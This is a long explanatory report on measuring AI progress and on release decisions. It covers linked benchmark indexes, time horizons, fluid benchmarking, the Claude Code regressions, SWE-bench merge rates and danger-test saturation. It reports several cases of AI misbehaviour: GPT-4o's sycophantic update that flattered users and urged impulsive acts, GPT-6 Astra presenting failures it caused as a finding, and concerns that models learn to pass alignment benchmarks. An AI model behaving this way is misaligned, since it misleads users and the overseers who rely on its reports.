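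*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) converts score gaps into time, because a gap in points means little to anyone who doesn't know the scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 31 points behind at 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

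Measuring the gap as a time lag avoids arbitrary units. Stretching or squeezing the scale would change the 31-point gap, but the same proprietary model would still be the first to match Kimi, so the lag would still be 93 days. The lag does depend on which tests the index includes, since another set could change the order of the models.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag has grown by a day every day since. The lag at release is therefore a fairer way to compare models from different years. By that measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Ergo was 175 days behind. These figures show no steady trend. They are also sensitive to small errors in the scores, because leading models come out weeks or months apart. A slightly higher score could match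 Kimi with a later model and cut its lag sharply, and Raschka gives no margins of error.

Differences in cost make charts of top scores over time harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* shows each model at the effort setting where it scores highest. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much per task. Some of the rise in top scores may therefore come from spending more on each answer. That is still progress, but it won't help a company that can't afford the highest setting.

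### Can one number describe a model's ability?

Both indexes assume that a single ability explains performance on every test. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index gives good reason to doubt this, since six different models lead its nine tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro is first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but 31 points behind the leader on HLE-Diamond. If a new suite tests a different mixture of skills from the old one, a model's position on the linked scale depends partly on which skills the designers added.

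*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, examined how many abilities a set of benchmarks measures. Ai2 collected the results of 100 models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. It then fitted an item response theory model that allows for several abilities, without specifying what each benchmark was meant to measure. Each time it ran the analysis, it found the same two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety.

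This partly supports using one number. The reasoning tests, which included GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MATH, mostly reflected the same underlying ability. But Ai2 chose six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks, so the analysis could hardly have found a separate dimension for a skill such as handling office documents. Models that reasoned better also tended to score lower on WMDP, which gives higher scores for not providing dangerous knowledge, so a single ability that raises every score can't explain the WMDP results.

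In response, Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, scaled to match the general one. In its example, a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160, but less well elsewhere. A more ambitious alternative, ADeLe, rates questions and models on 18 cognitive dimensions. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* reports that ADeLe is about as good as other methods or better at predicting whether a model will answer a given question correctly, and that its predictions are much more robust on unfamiliar sets of questions.

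A single score is adequate for measuring the overall pace of progress, but it is a poor basis for choosing a model for a particular job, such as handling refunds. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its index.

### Missing and selective scores

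Developers choose which results to publish, and if they leave out benchmarks on which a model did badly, the fit overestimates the model's capability. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk and reduces it by running benchmarks itself and by using independent leaderboards that publish both good and bad results. This helps most with the leading models, which many groups test. An older or obscure model may have few scores apart from its developer's own. The Progress Index should be less affected because Artificial Analysis runs its own evaluations.

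Independent testing doesn't help if a developer has tuned the model to the benchmark. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, its index understates how far those models trail the leading ones. Linking can't remove this bias because it uses the scores without correcting for tuning.

Too few shared models can also weaken a link. Epoch AI added older, easier benchmarks to connect early models to the rest. It also requires a model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which excludes models whose scores are all at the extremes. A model that scored above 90% on every benchmark would get no rating, so the index is "saturation-proof", as Epoch AI's launch post called it, only as long as someone keeps supplying harder benchmarks.

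Past scores can also change. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in, so a model's rating may shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. Anyone quoting a rating should give its date, and anyone comparing two models should use ratings from the same refit. Epoch AI did the underlying research with Google DeepMind researchers and funding from that company, and describes it as "just an early attempt" at joining benchmarks together.

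### Choosing tasks to suit the model

Linking can also work task by task. If every task has a known difficulty, two models can be tested on entirely different tasks and still get comparable ability scores. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses this to give each model the tasks that reveal most about its ability, much as some computerised exams give a student a harder question after a correct answer.

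They first estimate each task's difficulty and discrimination from the results of earlier models. Discrimination is the slope for a single task, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Ndzomga's rule for selecting tasks measured how informative a task is by p(1 − p) alone. The full formula also takes account of discrimination:

information = a²p(1 − p)

where a is the discrimination and p is the model's chance of success. If the model has an even chance of success, a task with twice the discrimination is four times as informative. After each answer, the method updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the most informative of the remaining tasks.

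Hofmann and colleagues estimated the task difficulties from 102 models on a public leaderboard, then tested the method on six other models. They took between 61 and 94 snapshots of each model during its training and measured them on six benchmarks, including MMLU. The table compares their method with the usual accuracy score on randomly chosen tasks:

| Measure | Tasks per benchmark | Random tasks | Fluid Benchmarking |
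|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting rank on a related benchmark (lower is better) | 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 |
| | 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation between snapshots (lower is better) | 10 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| | 50 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

Using 50 tasks, the method predicted a model's rank slightly better than 500 random tasks did, and its scores fluctuated less. It also delayed saturation. Over the last 30% of one model's training, accuracy on 500 random tasks from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, stayed about level, while the ability estimate from 500 selected tasks kept rising.

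Most of the method's improvement in predicting ranks came from switching from accuracy to ability scores on random tasks, and most of its reduction in noise came from selecting the tasks. Earlier researchers had criticised item response theory for making scores noisier, and Hofmann and colleagues confirmed this for two older methods that give every model the same small set of tasks.

The method also avoids many faulty tasks. Stronger models are often no more likely than weaker ones to match a wrong answer key, so questions with wrong keys tend to have low discrimination. Random sets of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in the sets that the method chose.

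These results are strong for models in training, but the largest model tested had 65 billion parameters and none was near today's frontier. The method also can't make a suite harder than its tasks are. If none of the earlier models solved a group of tasks, the fit gives them all the same maximum difficulty, and a much better model will quickly get through the easier tasks and reach that group. For this reason, Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting the difficulties regularly.

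The shop has results from only eight versions, so its difficulty estimates for 200 tasks would be very rough. The method is much better suited to large public benchmarks with many past results. Hofmann and colleagues also got better results from fitting each benchmark separately than from a single fit across all six, which is another reason to be cautious about putting every skill on one scale.

### Hours of human work as a scale

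METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that needs no anchor models. It times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a logistic curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people take. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts success half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon has an even chance on tasks that take people four hours, though it may finish them much faster.

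This is in effect the linking formula with each task's difficulty set in advance as the logarithm of its human working time, so METR can replace its tasks without running old models on the new ones, as long as it times people the same way. The scale is also much easier to explain than an index score of 174. But two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, so the choice of tasks still matters.

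A comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that Epoch AI's index measures general capability better than METR's scale because it draws on far more, and more varied, data. METR's scale mainly measures how consistently a model succeeds at longer coding tasks. The commenter accepts that the index is hard to interpret without knowing its scale.

The same progress also looks linear on Epoch AI's index and exponential when measured by time horizon. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so at 14 points a year the horizon would double about every four months. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contends that these are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis, and that neither axis really measures capability. A claim about the speed of progress needs a scale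 on which equal steps mean equal amounts, as they do with seconds. A claim that one model is ten times better also needs a true zero.

Hours have equal steps and a true zero, but only as a measure of working time. A model that can handle eight-hour tasks isn't necessarily twice as capable as one that can handle four-hour tasks, so a "linear" or "exponential" trend in hours can't be treated as a fact about capability itself. Claims about order are unaffected, such as that one model is better than another, or that Kimi K3.1 Pro reached a level 64 days after a proprietary model did. Such claims are enough for most decisions about which model to use.

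METR's time-horizon scale has no upper limit, but the tasks used to measure it are limited in length. In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. It warned that the estimate was extremely noisy because the model had nearly saturated the suite, even though METR had added more long tasks the month before.

The width of that interval follows from the curve. Suppose a suite's longest tasks take people eight hours, there are ten of them, and the odds of success fall by a factor of e^0.6, or about 1.8, each time the task length doubles. The table shows the horizon that the curve gives if these ten tasks alone determine its position:

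| Eight-hour tasks solved | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 21 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 40 hours |
| 9 of 10 | 101 hours |

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it would fail half the time. If that length is far beyond any task the model has attempted, a single task can more than double the estimate. Claude Fable 5.2 is 19 points above Claude Opus 4.6 on Epoch AI's index. If 5 points still meant one doubling of the horizon, Fable 5.2's would be about 14 times as long, or around 200 hours. A suite with few tasks longer than a working day couldn't test that estimate. Longer tasks would make a test possible, but timing three people on each of ten 200-hour tasks would take 6,000 hours of skilled work.

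## How far can suite scores be trusted when deciding on a release?

A high score on a sound suite is good evidence that a new version can do the suite's tasks, but weaker evidence that users will be better off. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released changes that passed their internal tests, then reversed them within days or weeks. Open-source maintainers who reviewed AI-written code that had passed a benchmark's tests would have rejected roughly half of it, even after an adjustment for how strict they were with human code. Suites are even less useful for showing that a model isn't dangerous, because once models routinely pass a test of a hazardous ability, developers can no longer use it to rule that ability out.

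### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three separate changes:

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| New code that wrongly kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
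| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April |

In Anthropic's tests of the first change, the model did slightly worse at medium effort but was much faster on most tasks. Some users had seen the program think for so long at high effort that it appeared to freeze, so Anthropic judged the trade worthwhile. Users then reported that the agent felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the new default, and after more complaints Anthropic changed it back to high. The suite had measured the loss in quality correctly, but no suite could measure how much quality users would give up for speed.

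The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that the reasons for each edit stay available to the model. The new code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive.

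This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. A suite that starts every trial in a fresh session, to keep the trials independent, misses any fault that appears only after a long history.

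The third change was a prompt instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no drop in quality. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

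A drop that small is easy to miss. If it was three percentage points, and the results varied from task to task as much as in the shop's comparison of 93% with 97%, the team would need about 840 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 200 tasks, the chance would be about 28%.

Running more evaluations helps, but it also produces more false alarms. If a team runs 20 independent evaluations, each with a one-in-forty chance of showing a significant drop by luck, a harmless change will set off at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. The drop in Claude Code is more convincing than a single bad result because it appeared in two models. Deleting one line of a prompt is also easy, so Anthropic had little to lose by acting on the drop.

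Anthropic now runs a broad suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It has promised gradual releases and longer trial periods for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence, and says more of its staff will use the exact version that customers get. These measures are well suited to the faults, but the post gives no figures for how many similar faults they would catch.

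The delay hurt the company. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks." Some users still didn't trust the company after it published its explanation.

Users' reports had exposed the problem slowly. Anthropic began looking into them in early March but at first couldn't tell them from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a similar delay the year before. Complaints about three infrastructure bugs began in early August 2025, but the company opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

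### The GPT-4o update that users liked in tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the update. Offline suites covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests mainly covered whether malicious users could get harmful help, and how the model answered questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". An A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and compared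 their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

OpenAI's offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. No pre-release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed those impressions against the offline and A/B results and decided to launch.

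The A/B test had a weakness that a larger sample wouldn't have fixed. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and the test then judged the model by the same kind of rating. OpenAI thinks the added ratings probably made the model more agreeable. A model trained to win approval would be expected to score well on approval, whether or not its advice was good.

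Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers' judgment. OpenAI agrees that it made the wrong decision. But it doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about versions that turned out fine, and without that figure we can't tell how much a vague doubt should count. If testers have doubts about half of all releases, giving them a veto would block many good ones.

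A doubt can also be a reason to write a new test. If a tester at the shop had felt that the assistant was too eager to please, the team could have written pairs of conversations with identical facts, where the customer insists on being owed a refund in one and merely asks for it in the other. If the assistant pays out only when the customer insists, it is giving way to pressure. A few dozen such pairs would take perhaps a day to write.

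OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early, but people who volunteer to test a chatbot may not be the ones who turn to it for personal advice. OpenAI says it hadn't fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for this.

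### What each kind of check can detect, and when

The table draws on the comparison of methods in Anthropic's guide to evaluations, and on the two cases above.

| Method | When the team gets results | What it detects well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product suite | Before release, on every change | Known kinds of failure | Anything that no task covers |
| Hands-on testing and reading transcripts | Before release, then weekly | Subtle faults and odd behaviour | Rare faults, since people can read only a small sample |
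| Structured grading by trained people | Too slow and expensive to repeat often | Quality that depends on judgement | Problems outside the grading criteria |
| A/B test | After days or weeks of partial release | Changes in what users do, such as finishing a task or coming back | The reasons for a change, and harm that users like or don't notice |
| Monitoring | After release | Errors and unexpected uses at full scale | Wrong answers that look normal |
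| Users' reports | After release, once enough people complain | Problems nobody anticipated | Problems that people don't notice or bother to report |

A/B tests are slow because detecting small differences takes a lot of users. Suppose the shop's assistant resolves 80% of conversations and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point drop. The test needs about 12,500 conversations, split evenly between the old and new versions. At 1,000 conversations a day, that takes just under two weeks. If the team cautiously gives the new version to only a tenth of customers, it takes five weeks.

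Monitoring covers every conversation, but the team still has to find the bad ones. According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, a support bot with 5,000 conversations a day and a 95% success rate fails 250 times a day. The article recommends reading the conversations most likely to have gone wrong, such as long ones and those with repeated questions or a user who sounds frustrated. This would not have worked well for detecting GPT-4o's flattery, because users who enjoy being flattered don't sound frustrated.

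Some companies therefore do little offline testing and rely on signals from real users. O'Reilly accepts that this may suit some products. It makes more sense for a film recommender, where a bad suggestion wastes a few minutes of the user's time, than for the shop, where each mistake may send money to the wrong person. A suite is also the only method in the table that can test thousands of situations without exposing anyone to the result.

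Anthropic compares the methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another, but this works only to the extent that the methods miss different problems. If a suite and an A/B test each miss 30% of bad releases, 9% get past both when their misses are unrelated, and 30% when they miss the same releases. OpenAI's suites had no test for sycophancy, and its A/B test counted sycophancy in the model's favor, so both missed the same problem. A second check is most useful when it measures something different from the first, even if it is less precise.

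### Would maintainers merge code that passes the tests?

A model passes a SWE-bench Verified task if its code passes the project's tests. In practice, a maintainer also reads the code and decides whether to merge it into the project. The faulty coding tests described earlier mostly rejected good work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines the opposite error, where the tests accept work that a maintainer wouldn't.

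METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch, and they either accepted it or asked for changes and gave the main reason.

Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%.

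After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 points lower than the automated ones, with a standard error of 2.7. The models passed the tests in about 56% of their attempts, so the adjusted merge rate was around 32%.

The adjustment is uncertain because the 68% acceptance rate for human patches comes from only 47 patches. Its standard error is almost seven points, which METR's margin of error leaves out. The gap would be about 22 points if the true rate was 61%, and about 28 if it was 75%. METR also tried a more lenient standard, which a patch met if the maintainer thought it was over 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half their automated ones, so maintainers' fussiness over details probably doesn't explain the gap.

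Some rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Code quality matters when choosing between models with similar scores on the automated tests. GPT-5 passed 61 of the 95 tasks, Claude Opus 4 passed 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 63, but METR found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

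METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write mergeable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. METR also found that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but that estimate had a standard error of 5.5 points, and the result weakened when METR included only the models that had led the field at release.

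A product team can run a small version of this study on its own suite. Suppose the shop's assistant passes 97% of its tasks, and the refund expert reads 50 of the passing conversations and finds 40 acceptable. The assistant then handles about 78% of tasks acceptably, with a standard error of six points. Repeating this every few months would show whether the suite and the expert are disagreeing more over time.

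### Scores on real work

Epoch AI tests models on jobs its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led one round, each meeting 65% of the grading criteria on average. In November 2026, Hong compared six slightly newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and all six fell short of the employee standard.

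A score of 65% doesn't mean the models could take over 65% of the work. Epoch AI says it would have rejected or sent back all of these tasks if a person had submitted them. The missing criteria may also be the hardest. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A manager who didn't know about the limit could have published a false result.

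Epoch AI's average leaves out some successes. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that models can do, the average will understate how much of the work they can take over.

The Remote Labor Index uses a stricter measure and a wider range of work, including architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare an AI agent's work on a freelance project with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.8.

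### When a model passes a test of a dangerous ability

Developers also test models for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as by attacking computer systems. In these tests, unlike in product tests, failure is the reassuring result. If any model with the dangerous ability would pass, a model that fails doesn't have it. A pass proves much less, because a test is usually simpler than the real activity and a harmless model might pass too.

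Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has the dangerous ability, and that a model with the ability would pass the test 95% of the time. The value of the test then depends on how often models without the ability pass:

| Harmless models that pass | Chance that the model is dangerous if it fails | Chance that it is dangerous if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | 70% |
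| 90% | 11% | 21% |

In the first row, a fail is very reassuring. In the second, general skills such as programming have improved so much that almost every model passes. A pass is therefore little evidence that a model is dangerous, but the test no longer provides evidence that the model is safe.

A test for dangerous capabilities can stop being reassuring long before scores reach 100%. Suppose a model solves 40% of the tasks in a hard cybersecurity test. That score is useful for comparing it with other models, but only a score close to zero would suggest that the model lacks the skill. At 40%, the model clearly has some of it, and an attacker may need only one success.

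Contamination may inflate such a score and make the model look more dangerous than it is. But the developer can't clear the model because of possible contamination, since a score that might come from memorized test answers is not evidence that the model lacks the skill.

Faulty tasks are a more serious problem in danger tests than in product suites. If a grader rejects correct solutions, a product looks worse than it is, and its team has a strong reason to investigate. In a danger test, the same fault makes the model look safer than it is, and the developer can release it sooner. A poor harness or too little time has the same effect. Low scores on danger tests therefore need at least as much checking as low scores on product tests.

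### What developers use instead

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the model's tests and risks, draws on much more than benchmark scores. Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones, a distinction set out in its policy. The judgement about new weapons depends on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model across the tests and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for this capability.

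Specific weaknesses can be better evidence than a total score when deciding on a release. A model might answer 95% of questions correctly and still make mistakes that would ruin a real project. But someone has to decide which weaknesses matter, and whether a user with some expertise could work around them.

Comparing each model only with the last can also miss how much small changes add up. If every new model is modestly more capable than the one before, each comparison will look reassuring, but the tenth model may be far more capable than the first. The developer therefore has to regularly assess what the model can do, as well as how it compares with the last.

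Anthropic uses both judgement and measurement to assess Opus 5.5's ability to do AI research. It judges that the model is far from able to replace Anthropic's scientists and engineers. It also says its internal measures don't show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that outside testers' findings were consistent with its conclusion.

The pace of development is a useful measure because it can't saturate as an exam can, but it is hard to tell how much AI contributes to it. If a company runs twice as many experiments as last year with 50% more staff and more computing power, AI may account for much or little of the increase. A sustained change also takes time to appear, and a release decision can't always wait for it.

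A developer can also survey its staff, for example by asking 20 researchers whether the model could replace a junior colleague. If all 20 say no, and they are a random sample, probably no more than about 14% of all the researchers would say yes. But the researchers could still be wrong, because they have used the same tools for the same few weeks and may all have missed the same ability. Their employer also wants to release the model, which puts pressure on them to say no, although anonymous answers would reduce it.

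Trials with people test more directly whether the model helps. The developer randomly assigns people to work with or without it on a safe substitute for the dangerous task. However, small trials give imprecise results. Suppose six of 30 people succeed without the model and nine of 30 succeed with it. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −12 to +32. This result isn't statistically significant, but it is compatible with the model more than doubling the success rate. To rule out a large effect, the developer needs the top of the interval to be low, which takes many more people. A newer model may be ready by the time the trial ends.

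If the available evidence can't rule out a dangerous ability, the developer can assume the model has it and add safeguards. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had used for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. It also temporarily widened the margin of safety against attempts to bypass its cybersecurity protections while it works on reducing false alarms. This is a sensible response to a saturated test because it requires evidence that the safeguards work rather than proof that the model is harmless. Anthropic says it found no evidence of a critical way around the safeguards, but how reassuring that is depends on how hard people searched.

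### Can outsiders check these judgements?

Much of the criticism is about how little outsiders can verify. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, tried to turn developers' reports into simple cards that readers could compare. They found that developers often run different tests, or run the same test with different versions, tools or settings. Scores on several familiar benchmarks were also clustered near the top. Some of the most important claims, such as OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as its "most aligned model", aren't benchmark results.

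Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the industry can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. She focuses on the risk of losing control of AI systems, which she says there is no settled way to measure. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra supports a role for outside auditors but worries that people are discussing audits before developers have made structured claims that an auditor could confirm or refute.

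Her criticism applies to dangerous abilities too, though less strongly. An outside expert can often check whether a model makes a particular technical mistake, but nobody yet knows how to check whether it would resist human control. Replacing judgement with scores wouldn't solve the problem, because the scores have stopped being informative. In the GPT-4o case, the testers' impressions were more accurate than the scores.

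Staff judgement deserves more scrutiny when it favours the company's interest. OpenAI's testers raised doubts about a product their employer wanted to launch, whereas a developer's staff who conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability are allowing the launch to go ahead.

A developer could make such a judgement easier to check by writing down, before testing the model, which weaknesses would keep the model below the danger threshold and how the developer will test for each one. Some details would have to stay confidential, but an independent evaluator could see them. If the next model no longer had those weaknesses, the developer would have to change its conclusion or explain publicly why it had changed its standard.

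## Should development aim at fixed targets or at ongoing improvement?

A team can write its tests in advance and work until the product passes them, or it can keep watching how people use the product and fix whatever is most wrong. Fixed targets make results comparable and failures hard to hide, but people can raise a score without improving the product. Ongoing improvement responds to what users actually do, but a team with no fixed tests can let its product get worse for months without noticing. Each approach makes up for some of the other's weaknesses, so most product teams should use both and limit how long they use any one target.

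### The common task method

In the 1980s, research on machine translation and speech recognition had run into obstacles. Liberman's *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* describes how DARPA, the US defence research agency, overcame them. DARPA set a common task with an agreed numerical score and shared training data, and researchers competed openly for the best score. Donoho's *50 Years of Data Science* credits this method with much of the success of predictive modelling. His version includes a referee, who scores the entries on test data that the competitors can't see.

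DARPA at first wanted protection against fraud, according to the abstract of a 2011 talk at AAAS, a scientific society. Developers can make a speech recogniser look excellent in a demonstration by choosing the recordings, and a hidden test prevents this. The larger benefit turned out to be communication, because researchers could see quickly which methods worked and a newcomer needed only a better score to get attention.

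Donoho (2023) argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* that such contests explain much of machine learning's rapid progress when researchers also share their data and code. Someone who hears of a better result can download the program, run it on the same data within minutes and start improving it. The contests' effect is hard to separate from other causes. Donoho estimates that the world's computing power has grown perhaps 10,000-fold since smartphones spread, and machine learning would probably have sped up without any leaderboards. But in the ImageNet results described earlier, models kept their order on new images, which shows that years of competition on one task can produce real gains.

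A target can stay fixed while the test items change. In CASP, a contest held about every two years since 1994, entrants predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Each round sets the same task with new proteins, so answers from earlier rounds are of little use.

Donoho thinks the full benefit requires all three practices. Some DARPA contests let entrants keep their code secret, so everyone learned who had won but not necessarily how. Today's benchmarks for closed language models have the same limitation. Buyers can compare models, but rival developers learn much less from the winner. A product suite can restore the benefit inside one company, because every engineer can see the tasks and the code that passed them.

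### Writing the test before the product can pass it

Anthropic recommends evaluation-driven development, in which a team writes tasks for a planned ability before the product has it, then works until the product passes them. Suppose a shop wants its assistant to refund orders that customers paid for with two cards. Two engineers could read that plan and disagree about what should happen if one card has expired. Writing the task forces them to decide. If they wait until the feature is live, they have to work out what counts as success from what the assistant already does.

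Fixed tests also make it safer to remove parts of a prompt. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Thariq Shihipar says the team cut the coding agent's system prompt by 80% for its newest models, partly because examples that had helped older models were holding newer ones back. Working out what to cut took many evaluations. Without them, a team cannot easily tell which old instructions still matter, and prompts tend to grow. Cat Wu, also on the team, says they run all their evaluations on each new model so they can switch to it with confidence if the results are better.

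Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar strongly favour evaluation suites, but in *AI Evals* they answer "Generally no" when asked whether teams should write evaluators before features. A language model can fail in endless ways, so a team that guesses at them may spend weeks on tests for mistakes that never happen. Husain and Shankar make an exception for rules with an obvious definition of success, such as never mentioning competitors.

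The two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to, because tests written in advance suit planned outcomes but not most failures. The shop already knows that a $40 refund split over two cards should return the right amount to each, so it can write that test now. It doesn't know that the assistant will confuse customers who share a surname, and it should wait for real conversations to reveal such problems.

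### Deming's case against numerical goals

W. Edwards Deming, a statistician known for his work on industrial quality, thought managers should stop setting numerical targets. The Deming Institute's *Fourteen Points*, from his book *Out of the Crisis*, calls for replacing quotas, management by objective and numerical goals with leadership. Curious Cat's *Deming on the problems with targets or goals* quotes his reason: "A numerical goal without a method is nonsense." The page also cites the management writer Brian Joiner, who lists three ways people can get better figures: distort the system, distort the data, or improve the system, which is usually the hardest.

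Suppose the shop's assistant passes each of its 200 tasks in 90% of trials, and a manager demands 93% by the end of the quarter. All three of Joiner's routes are open:

- The team could distort the system by making the assistant hand every awkward customer to a member of staff, if the graders count a handover as a pass.
- It could distort the data by rerunning the suite until it gets lucky. A single run has about a 9% chance of reaching 93%, but ten runs have a better than 60% chance of including one that does.
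- It could improve the system by repairing an order-lookup tool that sometimes returns the wrong order. If the tool causes eight of the 20 failures in a typical run, the repair raises the score to 94%.

Only the last of these starts from a study of why the assistant fails, and a manager who had asked for that study wouldn't have needed the 93% target.

Deming's argument is mainly about how targets affect people. He warned that "Where there is fear you do not get honest figures", and an engineer whose bonus depends on scoring 93% has something to fear, unlike one who uses the same suite to find faults. This is a good reason to keep scores out of performance reviews, but it gives little reason to delete the suite, since studying a process requires measurement.

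In *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky argue more broadly that optimising metrics leads to manipulation, gaming and a focus on the short term, especially in environments designed to exploit people's impulses. In a talk summarised in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), Thomas compares the number of students someone has taught with what those students understood. She recommends combining metrics with qualitative information, since any metric is only a proxy for what people care about.

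This criticism applies equally to many teams that reject evaluation suites. A team that guides development by retention or thumbs-up ratings is also optimising a metric, and that metric reflects users' impulses more than a test of whether a refund went to the right card does.

### When aiming at the goal gets in the way

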